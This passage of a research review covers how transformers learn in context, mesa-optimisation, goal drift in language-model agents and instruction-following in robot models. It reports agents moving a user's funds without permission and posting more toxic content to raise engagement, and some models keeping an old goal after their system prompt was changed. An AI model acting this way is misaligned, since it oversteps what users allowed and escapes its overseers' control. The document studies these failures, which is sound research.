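Maar and colleagues traced a later part of the process in Gemma-2-9B. While the model writes the second line, two attention heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. In four couplets, the researchers ran the model without steering but replaced these heads' outputs with those from a steered run. This reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations, such as "every trick" and "sun and rain". The heads attend to the same two positions throughout the line,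 but their output matters only at certain points, usually near the end. MLP layers 30 to 39 then turn the rhyme information into a preference for particular words. In this model, much of the choice therefore takes place after the heads have passed on the rhyme information. Nobody has traced the same step in Gemma-3-27B.

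## Learning algorithms and optimisers inside attention layers

The heads in Gemma-3-27B that carry a rhyme sound only move information for other layers to use. Some researchers make the much stronger claim that attention runs a learning algorithm. A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, and its attention layers may do this by gradient descent, the same method that trained the network. If so, a trained transformer would contain a second optimiser with its own objective.

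*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms for this idea. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is the base optimiser. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, the network is a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"), and the objective it searches with is its mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network and does not imply a smaller agent inside it.

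The definition depends on internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything itself; its designer did the searching. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Hubinger said that optimisation is notoriously difficult to define and that the paper had chosen a mechanistic definition.

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a mesa-objective could differ from the training objective. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors that are always red may learn to seek red things instead. The claim about attention involves the much simpler objective of reducing prediction error on the examples in the prompt.

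### One step of gradient descent in one head

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs x = 1, 2, 3 and y = 2, 4, 6, and then asks for the y that goes with a new x. A learner that assumes the rule y = wx can measure its error as

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The slope of this error is Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ, and gradient descent moves w in the opposite direction by the slope times a learning rate η. Starting from w = 0 with a rate of 1/14, one step gives

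w = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ = (2 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 6 × 3) / 14 = 28 / 14 = 2

which is the right rule. For a new x of 5, it predicts 10.

An attention head can get the same answer without computing w. Multiplying both sides by the new x, written x* here, gives

w x* = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ x*)

On the right, each xᵢ acts as a key, x* as the query and each yᵢ as a value, while the output matrix supplies η. For x* = 5, the scores are 5, 10 and 15, and the head returns

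(2 × 5 + 4 × 10 + 6 × 15) / 14 = 140 / 14 = 10

The two methods give the same result for every query because they compute the same sum in a different order. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proved this for vectors of any length and for starting rules other than w = 0.

The proof requires linear attention, which uses the scores directly, without a softmax. With the same keys, query and values, a softmax head would put 99.3 per cent of its weight on the third example and return 5.99. Its weights add up to one, so it could never return more than the largest value, 6.

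Stacking linear layers gives more steps. Each layer also updates the examples, subtracting from every y the part that the latest step has explained. At a slower rate of 1/28, three layers do the following:

| Layer | Values of y going in | Added to w | Total w | Prediction for x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 8.75 |

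The learning rate is fixed in the model's weights, so it suits only examples of a certain size. If x were 2, 4, 6 and y were 4, 8, 12, the rule would still be y = 2x, but one step at a rate of 1/14 would give w = 8 instead of 2.

### What training finds

To find out whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, each with a new rule and, in most experiments, ten examples. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent at the best fixed learning rate. After a correction for scale, averaging its weights with those from the proof left the error unchanged. The layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, as one would expect if both relied on a fixed learning rate.

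Models with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. They closely matched what von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every layer. Adding MLP layers let a model fit sine waves, because the attention layer could then learn a linear rule for inputs that the MLP had transformed. Restoring the softmax and layer normalisation made the match with gradient descent worse.

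*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that helps explain the single-layer result. They proved that a layer trained to the optimum performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which moves further in some directions than in others.

These models had an unusual training objective that directly rewarded learning from examples, whereas language models learn only to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) therefore trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, each item was a rotated or reflected copy of the previous one, plus noise. Every sequence used a different transformation, so a model could not succeed by memorising one.

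The first layer learned to combine each item with the one before it, as the previous-token head in an induction circuit does. This gave later layers pairs of inputs and targets to learn from. When given such pairs directly, a single layer of linear attention again learned a nearly exact gradient step. In a six-layer linear model, 16 numbers per head could replace 3,200 parameters with almost no loss of accuracy.

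The evidence for standard transformers, with softmax attention and MLP layers, is less direct. The researchers could replace any one attention layer after the first with a linear imitation and performance barely changed, provided the items had enough dimensions. Probes could read the next item more accurately from later layers, as they should if each layer improves the prediction. As sequences got longer, the error of a seven-layer model also fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of an optimiser the team had designed. The match is more convincing because they had tuned that optimiser to predict well, not to imitate the model. But a different algorithm that improves at the same rate could produce the same curve.

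Von Oswald and colleagues present their result as a toy model of mesa-optimisation and call for more work outside such controlled settings.

### Gradient descent or Newton's method

Gradient descent may be the wrong description of what transformers do, even on toy regression. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained GPT-2-style models with softmax attention and measured the prediction available after each layer. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. Iterative Newton's method fitted better, with each middle layer making about as much progress as three iterations.

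Gradient descent uses only the slope of the error, whereas Newton's method also uses its curvature. The iterative version repeatedly improves an estimate of the inverse of the curvature, which is 1/14 for the three pairs in the example. Suppose both methods start from w = 1, and gradient descent uses a rate of 1/28:

| Further steps | w by gradient descent | w by Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
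| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares it, with error measured as a fraction of the correct answer. Gradient descent would need seven steps to match three Newton steps, and 63 to match six. The gap widens when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then slows down badly, but Fu and colleagues' transformers did not. Recurrent LSTM networks trained on the same problems did not improve from layer to layer, so this way of solving them seems to depend on the transformer's design.

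The two accounts are similar. GD++ corrects for curvature, as Newton's method does, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work in which a variant of gradient descent matched the speed of Newton's method. The accounts also can't be told apart on easy problems. For example, with a rate of exactly 1/14, the single gradient step that gave w = 2 is also a Newton step. Both accounts describe a model that has learned an optimiser and whose layers reduce the same squared error a little at a time, but they differ on which optimiser it has learned.

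### Do language models learn this way?

The evidence is much weaker for language models trained on ordinary text. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposed that GPT models implicitly fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. It relied on the mathematical similarity between attention and gradient descent, and on similar behaviour in prompted and fine-tuned models.

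In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that showing some weights can perform gradient descent does not show that language models have such weights. In LLaMA-7B, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would need more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of examples, with no account of how the model would obtain that number.

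Shen and colleagues then compared LLaMA-7B with copies of itself fine-tuned on the examples from the prompt. Ordinary gradient descent averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. The prompted model's predictions changed with the order, and by more than those of copies fine-tuned with order-sensitive methods. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. It reached 42 per cent accuracy at classifying news articles with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 per cent, about what prompting achieved with a few. The prompted and fine-tuned models also ranked different tokens as likely.

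Causal masking weakens the argument from order. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, notes that adding a causal mask turns the construction into online gradient descent, which takes examples in turn and may never settle on the best answer. The theory therefore predicts some dependence on order in a language model. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer, and acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network. Their results are good evidence that prompting is not equivalent to fine-tuning, but leave open whether some layers perform a gradient-like step on features the model has already computed.

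Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may instead recognise the task and apply what it already knows. This must be at least part of the explanation, because no algorithm could learn "Nairobi" from a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo and then gives Kenya. The examples can only show that the answer should be a capital, and the model has to recall which one. Function vector heads fit this account well.

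Comparing behaviour has not shown which learning algorithm, if any, language models use when they learn from a prompt. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that they behave much like gradient descent and also much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. In the example with y = 2x, gradient descent gives 10 for x = 5 and the nearest-neighbour method gives 6. But the two methods would agree on many classification tasks, so a model that resembles both may be using either one or neither.

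Liang and Lai wrote in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (May 2026) that theorists now have a fairly complete account of which algorithms transformers run on labelled examples. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* still calls the mechanism of in-context learning an open question. Both claims are reasonable, because Liang and Lai are referring to models trained on problems such as regression, while the survey is about large language models.

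### Learning values from rewards

Some transformers also improve at a new task when their input contains a record of earlier actions and rewards. This is in-context reinforcement learning. One explanation is that their layers carry out temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method for estimating how much reward to expect from each state. The total expected reward, with later rewards counting for less, is the state's value. After each move, the method computes

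TD error = reward + γ × value of next state − value of current state

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and it then changes the current state's value in proportion to this error.

For example, suppose an agent moves from A to B to C and then finishes, receiving a reward of 1 only on leaving C. With γ = 0.9, all values starting at 0 and a learning rate of 1, one update per layer gives:

| After layer | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
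|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Information about the reward travels back one state per layer. A linear attention head can perform each update by using the visited states as keys, the state being evaluated as the query, and the temporal-difference (TD) errors as values. The head then adds up the errors from states similar to the query.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a transformer built this way approaches the true values as its number of layers grows, if the prompt describes every state and where it leads on average. They also proved that its weights are among the best possible for a model trained to predict values. The second result matters because a model trained only to predict values has no reinforcement learning algorithm to copy. Many earlier models learned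 by imitating records of such an algorithm at work, so it is no surprise that they behave like one. However, other weights may be equally good for predicting values, and the proof does not guarantee that training will find this transformer's weights.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, extended the theory to softmax attention. Their layer has two heads, one for the value of the current state and one for the value of the next. It weights each TD error by a softmax over the similarity between states. They proved that the error shrinks with depth if enough of each state's attention weight falls on visits to that same state. With γ = 0.9, that share must exceed 95 per cent, so the proof covers only cases where the softmax works almost like a lookup table. The method may still work under weaker conditions.

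Predicting values alone does not improve an agent's choices. Liang and Lai constructed a single linear attention block that updates a policy. It can carry out one step of SARSA, which learns the value of each action in each state, or of actor-critic, which adjusts a policy using a separate estimate of value. Blocks trained to imitate these updates closely followed the standard algorithms on new problems and produced near-optimal policies. However, attention computes only the update. A program outside the model uses the result to choose actions, collects new experience and feeds it back in.

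### Answers cached before the question

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined a trained model instead of constructing one, and found something different. They trained a three-layer transformer with softmax attention on navigation tasks inspired by rodent experiments. The model's input was a record of moves made while exploring a new environment, one move per token, followed by the agent's current state. It learned to output the best action. The environments were 5 × 5 grids and branching mazes, and the test maze had 127 states.

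In new grids, the agent performed close to the maximum after encountering the reward once. It took shortcuts in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for an agent choosing at random. Q-learning, a standard algorithm trained on the same records, did worse.

Fang and Rajan looked for two familiar strategies. One was model-free learning, such as TD learning, which stores how good each state or action is without predicting where actions lead. In the grids, a probe could read a value for each state, but it worked better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance to the goal than by the moves available, so the model was apparently representing geometry. In the mazes, the probe worked only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent from far away. A three-layer model making one TD update per layer also could not have covered longer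 routes.

Model-based methods plan a path using knowledge of where each action leads. If the transformer planned this way when choosing an action, it would need to retrieve the states between its current position and the goal. But blocking attention from the current state's token to the records of those states did not stop it from choosing correctly.

The model had done much of the computation earlier, at its memory tokens. In the grids, these tokens came to encode positions and the direction of the goal. In the second layer, the current state's token needed access to memories near the agent and the goal, probably to compute the angle between them. The final action followed that direction.

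In the mazes, moving back towards the root was the best action in most states. Only the six states on the path from the root to the reward required a left or right turn. Before the final layer, information had passed between the memory tokens, which then encoded which moves lay on this path. The final layer could therefore produce the correct action by attending only to memories of the current state.

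Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategy is neither model-free nor model-based in the usual sense. Their tests rule out the possibility that the model retrieves a path when it makes a decision, but the way it links moves backwards from the goal looks a lot like planning in advance. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-searching transformer also used spare positions to prepare parts of a path. An experiment that examines only the token where a model gives its answer could miss this kind of computation.

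The result shows that a transformer can learn quickly from rewards without running any of the algorithms researchers had expected. It does not contradict the proofs about TD learning, because this model learned from correct actions instead of values.

### Whether a prediction error is a goal

The regression models are mesa-optimisers only in a narrow sense. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimiser because it searches through possible parameters, so a stack of layers that gradually improves an implicit w arguably qualifies. A single layer is a doubtful case because it evaluates one formula without comparing alternatives or storing w.

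This objective also concerns only the examples in the prompt. The regression layers can reduce their error only by changing an internal estimate, whereas a heater reduces its error by warming the room. If two examples contradict each other, the estimate is a compromise between them. The algorithm has no step for finding better examples or influencing where they come from. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective.

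The models trained on artificial sequences provide a small example of a mismatch between what a model learned to optimise and what a new task required. When von Oswald and colleagues gave them regression problems in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, the models also treated y₁ as an input that should predict x₂, because in training every item had predicted the next. The mismatch led only to worse predictions, with errors that rose at first and then fell.

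Kulveit and colleagues suggested that models might learn to change the world to match their predictions. The update rules found in the regression models have no term for this, and the models' predictions were never fed back to them as input.

Value estimates have more to do with goals, because an agent can use them to choose actions. In Liang and Lai's system, the goal-directed behaviour belongs to the attention block, action-selecting program and environment together. Fang and Rajan's model chooses actions itself and represents the direction of a reward that it found in its input. This representation is a goal, in the sense of an internal cause, only if changing it would redirect the agent.

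## Sensors, feedback and goals in agents and robots

When a transformer's output affects its next input, researchers can test it by moving the target, pushing the system off course, or changing only the instruction. Studies of robot arms, and of language models that navigate grids or trade shares, have used all three tests.

### One cycle of sensing and acting

Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, guide an agent across a grid. Suppose one row of the grid reads "# A _ G #", where A is the agent, G the goal, # a wall and _ an open square. One cycle then runs as follows:

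1. A program writes the grid as text, with one token per square, and puts it after the rules and an instruction to reach G in as few steps as possible.
2. Attention heads bring together information from the instruction and the squares, and MLP layers transform it. If the prompt includes earlier moves, the heads can read those as well.
3. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, "RIGHT".
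4. The program moves the agent, so that the row becomes "# _ A G #", and puts the new grid into the next prompt.

The feedback loop runs through the program and the grid, which are outside the network, just as a thermostat's loop runs through the room. If somebody pushed the agent back a square, the next prompt would show its new position, so the model could correct the error without a record of earlier moves.

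The goal depends on both the prompt and the weights. The prompt contains the instruction and the position of G. The weights, which stay fixed throughout, make the model act on such an instruction and may also bias it toward outcomes that nobody asked for.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's moves with the shortest paths on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The agent made optimal moves 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Walls made more difference than size, with 100 per cent of moves optimal on open grids and 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, had no significant effect, so the agent was not relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

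The researchers then added keys to some grids:

| Grid | Result |
|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and the agent must fetch a key first | It reached the goal in 100% of runs |
| There is a key but no door | It reached the goal in 98.9% of runs and picked up the key in 17% |
| Two paths are equally short, and one has a useless key on it | It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs |

The perfect score with the door is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because the prompt explained that the agent needed the key to open the door. The results on the grid without a door, where the key was useless, are more revealing, because 75 per cent of the suboptimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, an association stored in its weights competed weakly with the goal in the prompt.

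The agent saw the whole grid at every step, so it never had to explore or remember. When the researchers hid the squares the agent had not yet come near and gave the model a history of its moves, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1 Thinking avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. Both models' reasoning dealt mainly with the current position and hardly mentioned past moves. These tests were preliminary and included no newer model.

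### Maps and plans inside the agent

Arghal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, on GPT-OSS-20B's internal states from the end of the prompt and from after the model had written its reasoning. The probes predicted the contents of each square, the upcoming moves and the distance to the goal.

| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
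| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Wrong by 3.16 steps on average | Wrong by 2.67 steps on average |

The map was coarse. Even on the largest grids, the probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. A simpler linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent of squares on 11 × 11 grids, so the more powerful probe may have computed part of the map itself instead of just reading it from the model.

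Longer plans were harder to read. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because a path often continues in the same direction. After the model reasoned, the probe did better on sequences of up to four moves and worse on longer ones. Reasoning therefore seems to shift these states from roughly representing the grid towards representing the immediate decision. The model's attention heads can still read the grid in the prompt.

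On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did (84.1 against 77.3 per cent on 11 × 11 grids). Two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid, so some wrong moves would be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance.

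To test whether these states cause the agent's moves, the researchers made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and patched states from one grid into the other. Patching a single layer changed none of the 456 actions they tested. Patching every layer at once changed the action, but only at the tokens showing the grid or just before the action. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to replacing the grid in the prompt, so it doesn't show where the model represents its goal. A probe can read the maps and plans from the model's states, but there is no proof that the model uses them.

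### Whether goals last

The grid-world prompt repeated the instruction with each new observation. On a longer job, an agent may get its instruction once and then work with a growing history. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether four language models kept to their goals in such a setting. Each model managed a simulated share portfolio. The prompt set one goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while emails and news articles pushed the model towards another, such as profit.

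Their main drift score compares how an agent invests with and without this pressure. If it puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is

0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2

Given a plain statement of the goal, the models scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

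In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted from the goal in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of history. In the hardest conditions, however, it kept a few shares it should have sold. All the models were more likely to leave old investments in place than to make new ones that conflicted with the goal.

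In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which held to the profit goal almost perfectly through 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer takeover test that also included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 returned to the goal within ten quarters. Most of the other models identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but did not sell the shares they had inherited.

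Menon and colleagues also replaced the goal in the system prompt partway through a run and left the history unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old one, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. In the models that kept the old goal, the record of past actions outweighed the stated goal, so an observer who read only the system prompt would predict the wrong behaviour. None of these models is current, and the results are better evidence of how drift can arise than of how common it is now.

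### Falling attention to the instruction

One proposed cause of drift is that the instruction gets less attention as the text grows. If a head spread its weight evenly across all tokens, a 30-token instruction would get half the weight in a text of 60 tokens and 1 per cent in a text of 3,000.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, made this proposal after having pairs of chatbots talk for eight rounds. Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following instructions such as "Always reply in French" and began to follow its partner's instead. In one head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the instruction's share of attention dropped from turn to turn but stayed almost level within each turn, whereas attention spread evenly over all tokens would also have fallen within turns. They acknowledge that these observations show only that drift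 and falling attention occur together.

They then increased the instruction's share of attention in every head from s to sᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. The model followed its instructions better, but its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell. Repeating the instruction during the conversation worked about as well for a similar loss in MMLU score.

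Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, isolated the effect of dilution by running models on two different prompts followed by exactly the same text. Any difference between their internal states must then come from the prompts. In the deeper layers of trained models, this difference shrank roughly in proportion to

t^(−0.6)

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt, so after ten times as many tokens about a quarter of it remains. When Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores enough to cancel the dilution, the difference stopped shrinking or even grew. This is causal evidence that dilution weakens a prompt's direct influence. But a prompt also has an indirect influence through the text that the model writes, since a model that has been answering in French can read its own French.

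Mildly boosting the prompt's attention scores made models follow instructions more closely, though they also began to echo the instruction's wording. In conversations, a boost that grew with the length of the text did no better than a constant boost of the same average size. These results show that more attention to an instruction helps, but not that a decline in attention caused the drift.

Context length alone explains little of the drift in the share-trading experiments. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with a nonsense sentence, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models copied the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this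 explanation were not statistically significant. This copying could depend on attention, since induction heads continue patterns found earlier in a text. Attention may therefore contribute to drift by retrieving past behaviour, even when the instruction still receives a lot of attention weight.

A reminder can reverse drift quickly. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes a conversation in which Llama 3.1 8B began to exceed a word limit as conflicting requests accumulated. It complied again as soon as a message restated the original rules. The recovery fits both explanations, because a reminder draws attention to the instruction and also interrupts the pattern.

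### Working memory and gating

In some theories of human working memory, one gate controls when new information updates a stored item and another controls which item a person uses. Transformers have no such gates built in, but *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) reports that an attention-only transformer developed similar mechanisms when trained on a task designed to require them. Because a transformer keeps every token, later queries have to select the newer entry for an item while the old one remains. The result shows that attention can learn selective memory when a task requires it, but not that language models maintain their goals in this way.

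A model may attend to the right item and still use it badly. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested language models on the N-back task, which asks whether the current letter matches the one N places earlier. With N = 2, the last letter in "B K B" is a match. On most of the matches that the models missed, the important heads attended to the right letter. Sharpening their attention hardly helped, but suppressing information about the other letters' identities usually did. Similarly, a model might fail to follow an instruction because competing text interferes after a head has found the instruction, though nobody has yet run Gong's test on goal drift.

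### Feedback that causes side effects

An agent can also cause harm by pursuing its goal too well. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan and colleagues describe an agent that posts on Twitter to attract engagement. It reads how its earlier posts performed and writes more controversial ones, which increases both engagement and toxicity. In another example, an account has too little money to pay a bill, so the agent moves funds from elsewhere without permission.

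The model's weights stay the same in both cases. The results of earlier actions enter the prompt, and the model adjusts its next action to do better on the stated objective, but this harms things the objective leaves out. Tests on single prompts would miss the harm because it develops over several cycles. This is good evidence of correction through feedback, but the objective comes from the user and the side effects need not be part of any goal.

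Later work found that an agent's stored history can also distort its behaviour in other ways. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased notes about a user changed how agents used their tools, and attention moved away from task-relevant information. Replacing overlapping words in the notes with synonyms reduced the drift score from 0.331 to 0.237, so most of the effect did not depend on shared wording. The experiment changed the notes but did not directly manipulate the attention weights, so it does not show that the shift in attention caused the drift.

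*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, says that context compaction can cause drift. In compaction, software replaces a long history with a shorter version, which can silently remove information. No attention head can retrieve an instruction that is no longer in the context. The survey also covers Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the context window was.

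### Whether robots follow their instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In many designs, a vision-language model processes both, and a smaller transformer called the action expert produces a short series of movements. The cycle then repeats with new camera images.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested whether the instruction affects what such robots do. The table shows how often four models completed simulated tasks with the correct instruction and with no instruction.

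| Model | Clear scene, with instruction | Clear scene, without | Ambiguous scene, with instruction | Ambiguous scene, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

All four models needed the instruction in ambiguous scenes, where the robot could do several things, but they often managed without one in clear scenes. The result for a fifth model, SmolVLA, depended on which tasks it had been trained for. The version trained for the tasks in the table failed every time in clear scenes without an instruction. A version trained for a different set of tasks completed 82.0 per cent of the easy tasks in that set, where the scene is also clear, without an instruction and 85.0 per cent with one. A model that uses an instruction may also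 not understand it. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

Training on scenes that each suggest one task probably encourages this. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model that received no instructions in training or testing and completed 44.6 per cent of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that did receive them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that robot models given an unusual instruction in a familiar scene often repeat the action they were trained to perform there. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a robot gets its goal from the instruction. The weights may hold several learned tasks, and the scene may determine which one the robot carries out.

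### Where the instruction enters the network

In all five models, information about the prompt reached the late layers. A simple probe on those layers identified the type of prompt with more than 99 per cent accuracy, even when the prompt had little effect on the robot's behaviour.

Wulff and Cangelosi (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026) looked for the layers where language affects movement in two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In both, language reaches the action expert only through attention. They altered the instructions and measured how much each layer of the expert contributed to the resulting change in the predicted movement. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects. In GR00T, naming an object that was not in the scene had about the same effect as using a synonym for the correct object.

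Language had most of its influence in roughly the first third of GR00T's action expert, which attends to the instruction at every fourth layer. The location is less certain for π0.5, because Wulff and Cangelosi made most of their measurements with a fast approximation to patching. Its results correlated at 0.95 with those of direct patching in GR00T, but at only 0.09 in π0.5. They also compared predictions with recorded demonstrations instead of running the robot, so their results show that words influence the movement, but not that the robot would do what the altered instruction said.

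Grant and colleagues provide better evidence of an internal goal. They removed the instruction and edited the vision-language model's internal state at the positions where the instruction would have been. In four of the five models (all but OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert), the right edit restored the choice of task, while random edits and edits from other tasks did not. In those four, a representation of the task therefore helps cause the robot's actions, as the internal account of goals requires.

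### What steering changes

Some interventions change how a robot moves without changing its task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied neurons in the MLP layers, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. They converted these vectors into token scores to find neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". In simulation, activating the "fast" neurons in OpenVLA made the arm move 27.7 per cent further on average than activating the "slow" ones. The researchers did not change the attention heads, so this control over movement comes from the MLP neurons.

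*When Vision Overrides Language* describes a way to strengthen the instruction itself. It compares the action a model predicts with the instruction to the action predicted without it, and amplifies the difference. For example, suppose the arm would move 2 cm left without an instruction and 1 cm left with one. Counting movement to the right as positive and tripling the difference gives

−2 + 3 × (−1 − (−2)) = 1

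so the arm moves 1 cm right. The method improved instruction-following, which suggests that the models had extracted something useful from the instruction but gave it too little influence.

Grant and colleagues also recorded the action expert's internal states during one task and inserted them while the robot was supposed to be doing another. The simulated arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6 per cent of episodes with π0.5, 52.1 per cent with SmolVLA and 57.0 per cent with GR00T N1.5. The π0.5 result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers inserted the states into the last two of the expert's 18 layers, where the network has nearly finished computing the movement.

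They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm, after moving the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. Without the inserted states, the arm went to the object's new position. With them, it went to the old position in all 50 trials, closing its gripper on empty air or on another block. The arm could still have used its camera to reach the object, so the inserted states had carried a movement to a particular place rather than a goal such as picking up that object.

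The unmodified arm's behaviour shows that π0.5 can use visual input to choose where to reach, though not reliably. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which small changes in the positions of objects reduced π0.5's success rate to 38 per cent or less. An open-loop planner could also have reached the moved object, because the object was already in its new position when the trial began. To test whether the arm uses feedback to correct its movement, researchers would have to move the object while the arm was reaching for it.
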